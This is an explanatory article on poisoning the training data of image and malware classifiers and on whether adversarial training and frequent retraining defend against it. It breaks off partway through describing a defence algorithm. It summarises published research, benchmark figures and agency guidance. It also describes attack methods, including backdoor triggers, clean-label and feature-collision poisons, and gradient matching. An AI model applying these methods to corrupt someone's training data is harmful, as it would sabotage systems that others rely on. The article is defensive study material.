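# Adversarial examples and frequent retraining as defences against poisoned training data

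## What data poisoning is and what the two defences do

Data poisoning means altering training data, or adding to it, so that a machine-learning model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate email, malware and harmless files, or photographs of different people. To train a classifier, a developer collects examples and attaches a label (the right answer) to each. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to reduce the loss, a measure of the mismatch between the model's answers and the labels. Because the model learns its sorting rule from these examples, an attacker who can change them can change how it classifies inputs.

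The first known attack of this kind, in 2006, targeted software that derived signatures of computer worms from network traffic, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Real incidents have followed. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, mentions extremists who submitted pictures of wheeled ovens, tagged as Jewish baby strollers, to corrupt Google's image search.

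Sources disagree about how hard such attacks are. Vassilev and colleagues call them difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with partner agencies, advises treating the poisoning of data gathered from the web as a viable threat that takes no great sophistication. Both can be right, because a hospital that trains on its own records is a much harder target than a company that trains on whatever it downloads from the internet.

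Two common defences are training on adversarial examples with their correct labels and retraining often on fresh data. Engineers developed the first to protect trained models from manipulated inputs, and adopted the second to keep models current as the world changes. Whether either also works against poisoned training data depends on the attacker's goal and how the poison works.

### What the attacker wants

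In availability poisoning, the attacker tries to lower a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs in general. For example, a spam filter trained on junk mail filled with the vocabulary of normal business letters might start discarding invoices and meeting invitations until the staff switch it off. In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model misclassify one or a few chosen inputs without altering those inputs. A door camera might recognise every employee correctly but mistake one particular outsider for the managing director.

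A backdoor is a planted rule that makes the model give the attacker's answer whenever a trigger pattern is present. With a backdoor, the same door camera would admit anybody wearing a certain pair of sunglasses. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. The attacker has to act twice, first by tampering with the training data and later by presenting the trigger.

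Operators tend to notice availability poisoning because it lowers accuracy, which they monitor. The other two kinds can leave accuracy almost unchanged. Experimenters therefore report two measures, and a defence can do well on one and badly on the other. Natural accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test data, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the attacker's intended answer.

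The simplest way to poison training data is to give an example a wrong label, such as marking malware as harmless while leaving the file unchanged. A person who checks the labels can catch this. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes the example itself, often too slightly for anyone to notice, and a human checker would accept its label as correct. Vassilev and colleagues point to malware classification as a natural setting for this attack, because anyone can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, while anti-virus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than backdoors with false labels.

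Cinà and colleagues also distinguish cases by who runs the training. A developer may train a model from random starting values on data collected from outside, download a pretrained model and fine-tune it by adjusting its last part on new data, or hire a contractor to do all the training. If the contractor is the attacker, neither defence helps, because both rely on an honest trainer to carry them out.

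### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a given model misclassifies it, although its true label is unchanged. For example, a few black and white stickers can make a vision system misclassify a road sign that any driver would still read correctly. This kind of attack, which researchers call evasion, happens after training and involves no poisoned data.

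Adversarial training is the best-known countermeasure. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it and Madry and colleagues developed it further. The developer generates adversarial examples against the current model, over and over as training proceeds, and trains on them with their original labels. The usual way to write the objective is:

> min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training input, such as a photograph, and y is its label. θ is the model's parameters, and L is the model's loss on an input when the target is y. δ is the change to the input, ‖δ‖ is the size of that change, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 255 and each may move by at most 8, then ε is 8. E is the average over the training examples. The inner "max" searches for the most damaging permitted change to each input, and the outer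 "min" is ordinary training on those worst cases.

In practice the search is approximate. For each photograph the algorithm computes which small pixel changes would raise the loss, takes a step in that direction, trims the result back to within ε, and repeats this several times before it updates θ. These steps add a lot of computation to training. Vassilev and colleagues add that the method usually lowers accuracy on clean data, and that stronger attacks during training give a more resilient model.

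Poisoning has a different structure. Cinà and colleagues describe it as a bilevel problem, one optimisation nested inside another. In simplified form:

> max over P of G(θ*(P)), where θ*(P) is the θ that minimises the loss on D and P together

D is the clean data, P is the poison, and G measures how well the trained model serves the attacker. Poisoning reverses the order of moves in adversarial training, where the defender chooses θ and an imagined attacker then responds with δ. In poisoning, the attacker moves first and the defender responds by training the model. A method designed for adversarial training therefore won't necessarily work against poisoning, and when it does, it works through a side effect.

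### Why the poison stays in the data

A toy example shows the side effect. Suppose a classifier uses two measurements to tell cats from dogs, which are equally common. Ear shape is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, but is wrong in 5% of photographs. A faint texture is +0.1 for a cat and −0.1 for a dog, and is always right in the training set, so ordinary training will favour it. If each measurement can be changed by up to 0.2, the texture can flip from +0.1 to −0.1, which makes it useless, while ear shape only falls from 1 to 0.8. The min–max objective therefore forces the model to rely on ear shape, and it gets 95% of photographs right.

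If the texture was a real property of cats and dogs, the developer has just thrown away five points of natural accuracy. But suppose an attacker painted the texture onto the training photographs, and in new photographs it appears at random. The ordinary model is then reduced to guessing, at about 50%, while the adversarially trained one still scores 95%. Every poisoned photograph remains in the training set. What changed is the feature that the model relies on. (A theorem puts this reasoning on a formal footing for poisons that stay within the defender's budget.)

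The same example shows the limits of this protection. The attacker can also choose how large a change to make, and a texture of strength 0.5 would survive a defence that allows changes of only 0.2. A backdoor trigger such as a pair of sunglasses makes a large change to a small part of the picture, so a defence against tiny changes across the whole picture may not stop it. False labels are a more basic problem. Vassilev and colleagues describe adversarial training as using adversarial examples "with their correct labels", but the y in the formula is whatever label the dataset contains. If an attacker has labelled a piece of malware as harmless, adversarial training produces altered copies and labels those harmless too.

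Removing poison is a separate task, usually called sanitisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early method that tests each sample in turn and excludes it if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. This shrinks the training set, and it works only if individual poisoned samples noticeably lower accuracy, which they may not do in a clean-label attack on a single target.

### Three practices under one name

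People use the phrase "add adversarial examples to the training data" for different practices, and they often cite evidence for one to support another.

Adversarial training uses examples that an algorithm computes against the defender's own model, not examples from real attackers. These examples become less effective as the model's parameters change, so the algorithm keeps making new ones.

In training on simulated poisons, the defender picks some inputs as simulated targets, crafts altered training examples that would push the model into misclassifying them, and then trains the model to give the right answers anyway. This matches the threat much better than ordinary adversarial training does, but the defender has to guess what kind of poison an attacker will use, and a real attacker may use another kind.

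The remaining practice is older and needs no optimisation. Analysts catch real attacks, label them correctly and add them to the next training set. Vassilev and colleagues report a case in which a commercial detector of phishing pages passed inputs it was unsure about to security analysts. Among 4,600 of these, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation-based methods. A model trained on relabelled examples like these would learn about tricks that real people use and that a search within a small ε might never produce, but it would not learn about attacks that nobody caught.

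The term "adversarial examples" can refer to a threat or a remedy, depending on who made the examples and whether their labels are right. NSA warns in its guidance that malicious actors may put adversarial examples into datasets to undermine a model, whereas in the training literature the term refers to a remedy.

Testing either defence against old, well-known attacks proves little. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, is a harder and fairer test. Vassilev and colleagues report that Tramèr and colleagues built adaptive attacks against 13 published defences against evasion and got past all of them. Adversarial training is among the few methods that have held up reasonably well against adaptive attacks, but those results are for evasion, and new experiments would be needed to show whether they also apply to poisoning.

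### Retraining, its interval and its window

Models go out of date even when nobody attacks them. New kinds of malware appear. A merger changes which files employees normally open, and a detector trained before the merger may flag the new pattern as an intrusion. Engineers call this data drift. *Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016), a paper on protecting one type of classifier from poisoned data, gives the example of a system that identifies people partly by how they walk. Valid users' gaits change, so the model needs updating.

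Laishram and Phoha describe two ways to keep a model up to date. With incremental updates, the developer continues to train the existing model as new data arrive. With periodic retraining, new data collect in a buffer, and the system trains a new classifier from them after a fixed time or once performance falls below a threshold. Relying on a threshold is a weakness in a defence, because a targeted attack or a backdoor may never lower overall performance enough to trigger retraining.

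An incremental update starts from parameters that the poison helped to shape, so what the model learned from the poison stays until later data happen to overwrite it. Retraining from scratch discards those parameters but not the old data, so a new model trained on the same poisoned examples is likely to acquire the same fault.

The retraining interval, which is the time between model updates, is easy to confuse with the training window, which is the span of past data used at each retraining. If a company rebuilds its spam filter from scratch every 7 days on the last 90 days of mail, a poisoned message that arrives today enters training within a week and is included in twelve or thirteen rebuilds before it drops out of the window. If the company switches to daily rebuilds and keeps the same window, the message is included in about ninety. It still influences the filter for roughly three months,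 and can begin doing so up to six days sooner.

Retraining more often does not by itself remove poisoned data. Training only on more recent data does, but the model then has fewer examples to learn from and retains less about rare cases. If a company keeps all its mail in the training data forever, the poisoned messages stay there unless somebody finds them. Frequent retraining does let a developer replace a bad model quickly once the bad data are out. It also adds to the attack surface, the set of points at which an attacker can influence a system, as Laishram and Phoha noted a decade ago.

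Operators also have to tell drift from an attack. NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to be an attempt to compromise the model. This rule suits a clumsy availability attack, but it gives little protection against an attacker who adds poison gradually, and hardly any against one who wants a single misclassification.

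### What official guidance recommends

Government bodies currently recommend both measures, but for other problems. Vassilev and colleagues list adversarial training as one of three mitigations that have proved resilient against evasion, along with methods that average a model's answers over random noise and methods that verify its behaviour mathematically. They give different mitigations for poisoning of predictive models, the class that includes classifiers. For availability poisoning, they list sanitisation and robust training, which includes methods such as letting several models vote or trimming the loss. For targeted poisoning, which they call "notoriously challenging" to defend against, they suggest access controls, checks on where data came from, and differential privacy, a technique that limits the influence of any single record. They list retraining among the backdoor mitigations,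 as a repair after someone has detected the backdoor. NIST's catalogue entry for their report shows no edition later than March 2025.

The NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom make much the same distinction in their joint guidance of May 2025. They recommend regular retraining on the latest data to address drift. They propose countering poisoning by removing anomalous data points, sanitising the data before every training or fine-tuning run, securing the training pipeline, and combining several models so that the unaffected ones can outvote any that are poisoned.

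One item in it does come close to the idea of adding examples. NSA suggests enlarging the training set, such as with slightly varied copies of existing samples, so that good data outnumber the poison and the model "forgets" it. These copies resemble those used in adversarial training, except that nobody selects them for being the hardest for the model. The agencies say that the poisoned examples must be few, and that the measure works only during training and can't repair a finished model.

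The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued newer guidance on AI supply chains with agencies from seven other countries, and last updated it in March 2026. The agencies say that prevention is often more effective than detection for data risks. Their mitigations for those risks include quarantining and testing outside data, using trusted sources, sanitising data and using ensembles of models, but not adversarial training or frequent retraining.

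## Correctly labelled images with small hidden changes

None of that guidance recommends adversarial training against poisoned data, but there is strong evidence for using it against one kind of poisoning, clean-label availability poisoning. The attacker leaves every label unchanged and alters each training image too slightly for anyone to notice. A network trained on these images fits them almost perfectly but fails on ordinary new ones.

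Checking the labels doesn't help here because the labels are all correct. Filtering out the altered images isn't much better, since the attacker may have altered the whole training set, which would leave the developer with no data. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) proposed adversarial training as a way to keep the altered images and still get an accurate model, and supported it with a theorem and experiments.

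In much of this research, the "attacker" owns the data and so can alter every image. For example, a social media company could alter its users' photographs before publishing them, so that anyone who scraped the site would get images that were useless for training. Researchers call such images unlearnable data. They call whoever alters the images the attacker and whoever trains on them the defender, even when the attacker's actions are more justified.

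### A bound on the damage

The theorem compares two quantities. The natural risk R_nat(f, D) is the average loss of a classifier f on the original data D. The adversarial risk R_adv(f, D̂) is its average loss on the poisoned data D̂ after someone has made the most damaging change of up to ε to each image. Adversarial training on the poisoned data tries to make the adversarial risk small. Theorem 1 is:

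> R_nat(f, D) ≤ R_adv(f, D̂), whenever D̂ lies within ε of D

"Within ε" means that every original image can be paired with a poisoned one that has the same label and differs from it by at most ε. (Formally, the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is at most ε.)

The proof starts with a photograph of a cat and its poisoned copy, which differ by at most ε. Adversarial training uses the image within ε of the copy on which the model's loss is highest. The original is also within ε of the copy, so the model's loss on it can't exceed that highest loss. This holds for every pair, so the average loss on the originals can't exceed the average of the highest losses around the copies.

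If a model gets at most 15% of the poisoned images wrong, even after the worst permitted change to each one, then it gets at most 15% of the originals wrong. The developer doesn't need to know which images the attacker altered or how. The result holds for any classifier and any way of measuring the size of a change.

The defender's ε has to be at least as large as the attacker's, however, or the original image may lie outside the region that the defender considers. A change of size ε must also never change an image's correct label, for example from cat to dog. The model also has to generalise from its training images to new ones, as Tao and colleagues point out. Most importantly, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the adversarial risk is small. If the adversarial risk is 50%, the natural risk can be as high as 50% too.

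### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tao and colleagues used a simple model to show what adversarial training does to such poison. The model has two equally common classes, +1 and −1, which we can call cats and dogs. One strong feature averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Each of d weak features averages +η for cats and −η for dogs, where η is small. Every feature has random noise with standard deviation σ.

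A single weak feature is almost useless, but thousands of them together are informative because their noise largely cancels out. The best classifier for clean data gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a weight of η, adds up the weighted features, and predicts "cat" if the total is positive. Its accuracy is Φ(√(1 + dη²)/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With σ = 1, η = 0.01 and 10,000 weak features, the accuracy is 92.1%.

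Suppose the attacker can shift every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.02 here. This shift is tiny compared with the strong feature but large compared with the weak ones. The attacker can use it in two ways.

One way is to reverse the weak features, so that they average −0.01 for cats instead of +0.01. The best classifier for the poisoned data then gives them negative weights. Its accuracy on unaltered images of cats and dogs is Φ((1 − dη²)/(σ√(1 + dη²))), which is 50% with 10,000 weak features and 9% with 40,000.

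The other way is to exaggerate the weak features, so that they average +0.03. The classifier then gives them three times the weight they should have. This does less damage, because the weak features still point towards the correct class. Tao and colleagues proved that reversal always does more harm than exaggeration.

Suppose the defender uses adversarial training with the same budget of 0.02. If the attacker reversed the weak features, each one averages −0.01 for cats, and a worst-case shift of 0.02 more than cancels that. Any weight on a weak feature then makes the worst case worse, so the best robust linear classifier uses only the strong feature. Its accuracy is Φ(1/σ), or 84.1%, however many weak features there are.

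If the attacker exaggerated them, the worst-case shift brings their average back from 0.03 to 0.01, which is the honest value. The strong feature falls slightly, from 1 to 0.98. The resulting classifier is almost the same as the best one for clean data. The formulas give these natural accuracies:

| Training data | Standard training, 10,000 weak features | Adversarial training, 10,000 | Standard training, 40,000 | Adversarial training, 40,000 |
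|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.1% | 84.1% | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| Weak features reversed | 50.0% | 84.1% | 9.0% | 84.1% |
| Weak features exaggerated | 89.7% | 92.1% | 98.4% | 98.7% |

Adversarial training never does badly in this table, but it lowers accuracy noticeably when the data are clean, because the model stops using the weak features without any benefit. It also gets a better result from exaggerated data than from clean data. The same thing happens with real photographs, so it is not just a quirk of the arithmetic.

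### Six attacks on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a widely used image-recognition network, on six poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. The attacker and the defender could each change any pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a limit usually written as 8/255.

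One of the attacks, L2C, came from earlier work by Feng and colleagues. It trains a separate network to produce harmful changes, and took more than five days to run. Tao and colleagues designed the other five, which took less than 40 minutes each. These push an image towards a wrong class, push it towards its own class so that an ordinary model classifies it more easily than it should, or add a random pattern. Some compute a separate change for each image, and others use one pattern for the whole class.

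| Poison | Standard training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| L2C | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |
| Towards a wrong class, separate changes | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Towards its own class, separate changes | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| Towards a wrong class, one pattern per class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
| Towards its own class, one pattern per class | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
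| Random, one pattern per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so standard training on most of these datasets was nearly useless. With adversarial training, the worst attack lowered accuracy by only 2.34 points compared with adversarial training on clean data. Two of the attacks raised accuracy slightly, including the one that pushes each image towards its own class. The same happened with exaggerated features in the table above.

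The random patterns are perhaps the most surprising case. They took about six seconds to produce, and every photograph kept all its normal content. But the network seems to have relied almost entirely on the pattern, since it was the easiest way to tell the classes apart in training. The same attack failed against DenseNet-121, a different network design.

Training with random noise, in which the developer adds random changes of the same maximum size, helped little except against the random patterns, where accuracy still reached only 27.56%. A random change rarely lines up with the attacker's pattern, so the pattern still reliably predicts the label. Adversarial training searches for the changes that do the most damage, and erasing the attacker's pattern does a lot of damage if the model relies on it.

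Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two don't mean much, but the overall result is too large to be an accident. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models typically get only about half of the images right under attacks with this budget, so the theorem would guarantee about 50% natural accuracy. The models did much better than that, with more than 80%.

The price is the 9.44 points that adversarial training costs on clean data. Whether to pay it depends on how likely poisoning is. If the data are poisoned in one of these ways, the developer gains between 25 and 77 points, and if they are clean, the developer loses more than 9. A variant called FAT, which uses gentler adversarial examples, reduced the loss to about 7 points and still scored at least 84.22% against all six attacks. (Adding clean images to the poisoned ones also helped.)

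### Choosing the defender's budget

In these experiments the defender knew the attacker's budget. A real developer would have to guess it, and could guess too high or too low.

If the defender's budget is too small, the theorem no longer applies, and the poison may still work. If it is too large, the bound holds but is loose, and the model may ignore genuine, useful features. Tao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a different measure of size, the overall length of the change across all pixels (the ℓ2 norm). The attacker's budget was 0.5. A defence budget that was too large reduced accuracy slightly, while one that was too small left much of the damage in place.

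The best defence budgets were below 0.5, at about 0.4 against the patterns computed for a whole class, about 0.25 against separate changes to each image, and about 0.1 against random patterns. Matching the attacker's budget is enough for the guarantee, but a particular attack may require less. These results suggest that a developer who is unsure should choose a budget that is too large rather than too small, at least when the attacker's changes must be invisible and therefore small.

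The kind of change the defender allows matters as well as its size. Shah and colleagues built a dataset by placing a handwritten digit above each photograph, always a zero for a car and a one for a truck. Networks learned to classify the images by the digit alone, so when the researchers randomised the digits, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Adversarial training that allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) didn't fix this.

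Tao and colleagues made the defence work by letting the imagined attacker change the digit without limit but not the photograph. Accuracy with randomised digits rose to between 88.6% and 91.2%, depending on the network. But they knew exactly where the misleading feature was, which a developer who downloads a million images does not know.

### Why adversarial examples make strong poisons

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, used ordinary adversarial examples as the poison. They trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images, altered every training image until that network misclassified it, and kept the original labels. A new ResNet-18 trained on the altered images got 6.25% of clean test images right, which is worse than guessing. Training on clean data gave 94.56%. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a version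 of the attack reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%.

This poisoning can work even though adversarial training also uses adversarial examples with their original labels, because the poisoner computes one altered version of each image in advance and the victim's model only has to fit that version. An adversarially trained model has to classify every input within ε of each image correctly.

The poison works by training the network to associate real features with the wrong class. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a dog until a network classifies it as a cat. To a person it still looks like a dog, but it now contains faint patterns that networks use to recognise cats. A new network trained on this image with the label "dog" learns to associate those patterns with dogs. It then classifies real cats, which have the same patterns, as dogs.

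Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. When they altered all the images in a class to resemble one other class, the victim confused exactly those pairs. When they gave each altered image the label that the attacker's network assigned to it, so that the altered dog was labelled "cat", accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. The altered images therefore contained plenty of useful information, but their original labels didn't match the features that a network uses to classify them. Relabelling isn't a practical defence, though, because the defender would need the attacker's network, or the clean data to train a similar one.

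The victim also classified 99.99% of the altered training images correctly but only 6.16% of their clean originals. For this network, an ordinary photograph is itself an adversarial example, a small change away from an image it classifies correctly. That explains why adversarial training helps. It restored accuracy to 83.01%, while the next best defence tested, a form of differentially private training, reached 24.61%. Methods that blur images or mix them together all stayed below 16%.

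According to *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), adversarial examples need more than the usual 20 steps of optimisation to poison a network in this way, and 250 steps are enough.

Fowl and colleagues were less enthusiastic about the defence than Tao and colleagues. Adversarial training requires extra computation, and it can reduce accuracy far more on large datasets than on CIFAR-10. Fowl and colleagues cite a larger network, ResNet-50, whose accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.13% to 47.91% with adversarial training on clean data. They expected poisoned data to make the loss worse.

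Their own experiments suggest that developers who are sure a fifth of their images are clean may do better with standard training on only those images, which also takes less computation. On CIFAR-10, standard training on a clean tenth of the data gave 82.30% accuracy, about the same as adversarial training on the whole poisoned set, and a clean fifth gave 87.90%. On ImageNet, a clean fifth gave 53.48%, which is higher than the adversarially trained ResNet-50 achieved with all the data clean.

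The developer might not need to separate them. When Fowl and colleagues trained on a mixture of 20% clean images and 80% poisoned ones, accuracy was 88.23%, slightly above the result for the clean images alone, so the poisoned images were close to useless as training data but did no harm. *When Priors Backfire* (2026), a paper on unlearnable data, also found that adding altered images to clean ones usually changes accuracy little, although its own attack pushed accuracy slightly below that of training on clean images when it covered 10% to 30% of the data. This kind of poisoning is a serious threat mainly when one party controls nearly all the training images.

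### Poison designed to survive adversarial training

Once adversarial training became the standard defence, attackers started designing poison to counter it. Fu and colleagues computed the changes with an adversarially trained network instead of an ordinary one. Most researchers still believed that poison could hardly hurt an adversarially trained model if the defender's budget was at least as large as the attacker's.

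Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, challenged this belief with an attack called EntF, short for entangled features. EntF makes the classes harder to tell apart, whereas earlier attacks mostly added a misleading pattern that the network could use to distinguish them. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions of EntF. Both work in a network's feature space, where images the network treats as similar lie close together. One pushes each image away from the centre of its own class, and the other pulls it towards the centre of the nearest other class.

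With both budgets at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, EntF reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained model by 13.31%. Wen and colleagues report that this is seven times the effect of existing attacks, which would mean those attacks reduced accuracy by about 2%, close to the worst loss in Tao and colleagues' experiments. Wen and colleagues also equate EntF's effect to discarding 83% of the training data. This fits separate measurements from Tao's group, in which adversarial training on clean images gave 82.17% accuracy with the full training set, 70.99% with a fifth of it and 63.90% with a tenth.

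A one-dimensional example shows why this is compatible with Theorem 1. Suppose cats sit at +1 on a line and dogs at −1, and both budgets are 0.6. If the data are clean, a worst-case shift of 0.6 moves the cats to +0.4 and the dogs to −0.4. A threshold at 0 still separates them, so the adversarial risk is zero.

Now the attacker moves the cats to +0.4 and the dogs to −0.4 before training. From there, a shift of 0.6 can take a cat as far as −0.2 and a dog as far as +0.2. The two ranges overlap, and any answer a classifier gives in the overlap is wrong for one class. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, no classifier can have an adversarial risk below 50%.

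A classifier with its dividing line at −0.3 gets every original cat and dog right, but its adversarial risk is exactly 50%. That is the same risk as for a classifier that calls everything a cat and gets half of the originals wrong, so adversarial training doesn't favour the more accurate one. The theorem holds for both, but a guarantee that the error won't exceed 50% is useless when there are only two classes. Matching the attacker's budget is therefore necessary for the guarantee, but it doesn't ensure that the guarantee is useful.

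The example also shows the defender's dilemma in choosing a budget. A larger budget would increase the overlap, while a smaller one would reduce it but leave the original images outside the region that the theorem covers.

EntF is still much weaker than the earlier attacks are against standard training. A loss of 13 points leaves a usable model, whereas the earlier attacks left models almost useless. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, also class EntF as ineffective against standard training. The attack could therefore fail if the attacker doesn't know how the victim will train, although Wen and colleagues report that a hybrid attack can damage both standard and adversarially trained models.

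### Poison that raises accuracy

An attacker can also leave natural accuracy alone and try to undermine the original purpose of adversarial training, which is to protect a finished model from manipulated inputs. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, called this a stability attack.

The poison exaggerates weak features that do go with the correct class. In the model with cats and dogs, adversarial training seemed to work perfectly against this poison, because it produced almost the same classifier as standard training on clean data. But that classifier is fragile. With 40,000 weak features, it gets 98.7% of ordinary inputs right, and only 9% right if somebody shifts every feature of a new input by 0.02 in the worst direction. A classifier that used only the strong feature would get 83.6% right under the same attack.

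The effect on CIFAR-10 was similar but less extreme. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 adversarially, with both budgets at 8/255, then tested it on clean images and under AutoAttack, a demanding set of attacks on trained models.

| Training data and defence budget | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Poisoned, 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
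| Poisoned, 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

The poison raised natural accuracy by almost 6 points and lowered accuracy under attack by more than 11, so a developer who checked only natural accuracy would think the model had improved. Tao and colleagues found the same pattern on three other image collections, but in each case they poisoned the entire training set. When 80% of the CIFAR-10 images were clean, the poison had almost no effect.

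A larger defence budget solved the problem in these tests because it allows for both the poisoning and later tampering. The poisoned copy of an image may lie ε away from the original, and someone who later tampers with the original can move it by another ε, possibly in the opposite direction. The tampered image may then be 2ε from the copy that the model saw in training. Tao and colleagues proved that a defence budget of 2ε is always large enough to guarantee protection against changes of size ε to the originals. In practice they recommend about 1.5 to 1.75 times ε. As with Theorem 1, this guarantee is useful only if the model can achieve a low adversarial risk with such a large budget.

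The right budget therefore depends on what the developer wants to protect. The defender's budget should at least match the attacker's to preserve natural accuracy, and may need to be up to twice the attacker's to preserve accuracy under attack as well. The 14/255 budget lowered natural accuracy to 80.00%, and Tao and colleagues warn that finding the right value takes many slow training runs.

### Unlearnable data in 2025 and 2026

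Attackers now have little left to gain against standard training. Zhu and colleagues compared nine kinds of unlearnable data on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 given standard training on any of them scored between 9.95% and 24.17%. Their own method, MI-UE, produced the lowest score. It makes a network's internal features for altered images of the same class as similar as possible, so that those features carry less information about the features of the clean images. Zhu and colleagues report that MI-UE also does more damage than earlier attacks when the victim uses adversarial training.

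Zhu and colleagues found that some effective attacks leave no simple pattern that identifies the class. This complicates the usual explanation of unlearnable data. Many researchers think the changes work by giving the network such a pattern as a shortcut, so that it can identify the class without using the object itself. Zhu and colleagues also found that deeper networks are harmed more than shallow ones, so moving to a bigger model is unlikely to help by itself.

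Claims that an attack resists adversarial training may overstate the damage it does. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that adversarial training on its altered images reached only 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points below training on the originals, and calls the resulting model largely unusable. But the implied 96% baseline probably comes from standard training. If so, some of the gap is accuracy that adversarial training normally loses even without poison. That loss was more than 9 points in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Tao and colleagues.

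Defenders have been looking for methods that reduce accuracy less. Several of these methods transform the training images, such as by converting them to greyscale or compressing them as JPEGs, to try to destroy the attacker's pattern. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, combined this approach with the idea behind adversarial training. They first train a network on the images the attacker altered until it relies on the attacker's pattern. Then an algorithm searches up to 18 kinds of transformation, including shearing, blurring and colour changes, for combinations that raise this network's loss while keeping the object recognisable. Finally, they train a new network on images transformed this way.

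This replaces the limit on pixel changes with a different set of permitted changes, which could matter a great deal. Dang and colleagues mention an attack called One-Pixel Shortcut, which alters a single pixel in each image. Turning that pixel from black to white changes it by 255, so a defence that allows changes of up to 8 gives no guarantee against the attack.

The results are good but not clearly better than those of adversarial training. The new defence reached 80.0% on images protected by error-minimising noise, one of the original methods for making data unlearnable, and 85.88% on images protected by another method, NTGA. Tao and colleagues got 83.67% and 82.99% on the same two kinds of poison with plain adversarial training in their 2022 experiments, although the set-ups differed. The transformations also don't carry over well to unfamiliar poison. Choosing transformations at random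 worked better on two kinds that the search had not covered.

Unlearnable data has other weaknesses. *When Priors Backfire* is about its vulnerability to pretraining, in which the defender starts from a network already trained on other images. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* mentions a finding that slightly adjusting the parameters of a network trained on such data can restore its performance. Attackers are adapting too. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of ways to protect images, lists a method called Armor that shields unlearnable data against transformations.

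However, the timing favours the defender. The owner of a photograph has to choose one set of changes before publishing it and can't revise the copies that other people have already downloaded. Anyone who keeps a copy can wait for a better defence before training on the photograph.

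## Training on simulated poisons against targeted and label-flipping attacks

Adversarial training works well against availability poisoning, but the theorem behind it limits only the average error, so it helps little against a targeted attack. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who makes the model misclassify one of the 10,000 test images raises the error rate by 0.01 percentage points.

Targeted poison also works differently. Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify a particular photograph of a frog as an airplane. In a feature-collision attack, the attacker slightly alters correctly labelled photographs of airplanes so that the network's internal features for them resemble its features for the frog. When the developer retrains the network's last layer with these photographs in the training data, the layer learns to associate those features with the label "airplane", so the network labels the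 frog an airplane too.

Ordinary adversarial training prepares a model for changes to the image it has to classify, but here the attacker changes the airplanes in the training data to affect how the model classifies the frog. Adversarial training still hinders the attack because it makes a network less sensitive to small changes of any kind. But the developer has to accept the drawbacks of protecting every image when the attacker is targeting only one.

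*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) keeps the framework of adversarial training but replaces the adversarial examples with simulated poisons.

### How the algorithm works

The main attack they simulate is gradient matching, which comes from *Witches' Brew* (2020). A gradient lists how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, and each training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Let g_poison be the gradient for an altered airplane with its correct label, and g_target the gradient for the frog with the false label "airplane". A training step of size η on the altered airplane changes the loss for the frog with the false label by about:

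> −η × (g_target · g_poison)

The product in brackets is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. Each training step on an airplane then brings the model closer to calling the frog an airplane too. The attacker alters the airplanes to make the two directions as similar as possible.

The defence of Geiping and colleagues simulates this in every batch of training images:

1. Assign each image in the batch at random to a poison group, with probability s, or to a target group. With a batch of 128 and s = 0.75, about 96 images become poisons and 32 become targets.
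2. Choose the false label that the simulated attacker wants for the targets. This is the most common label in the poison group.
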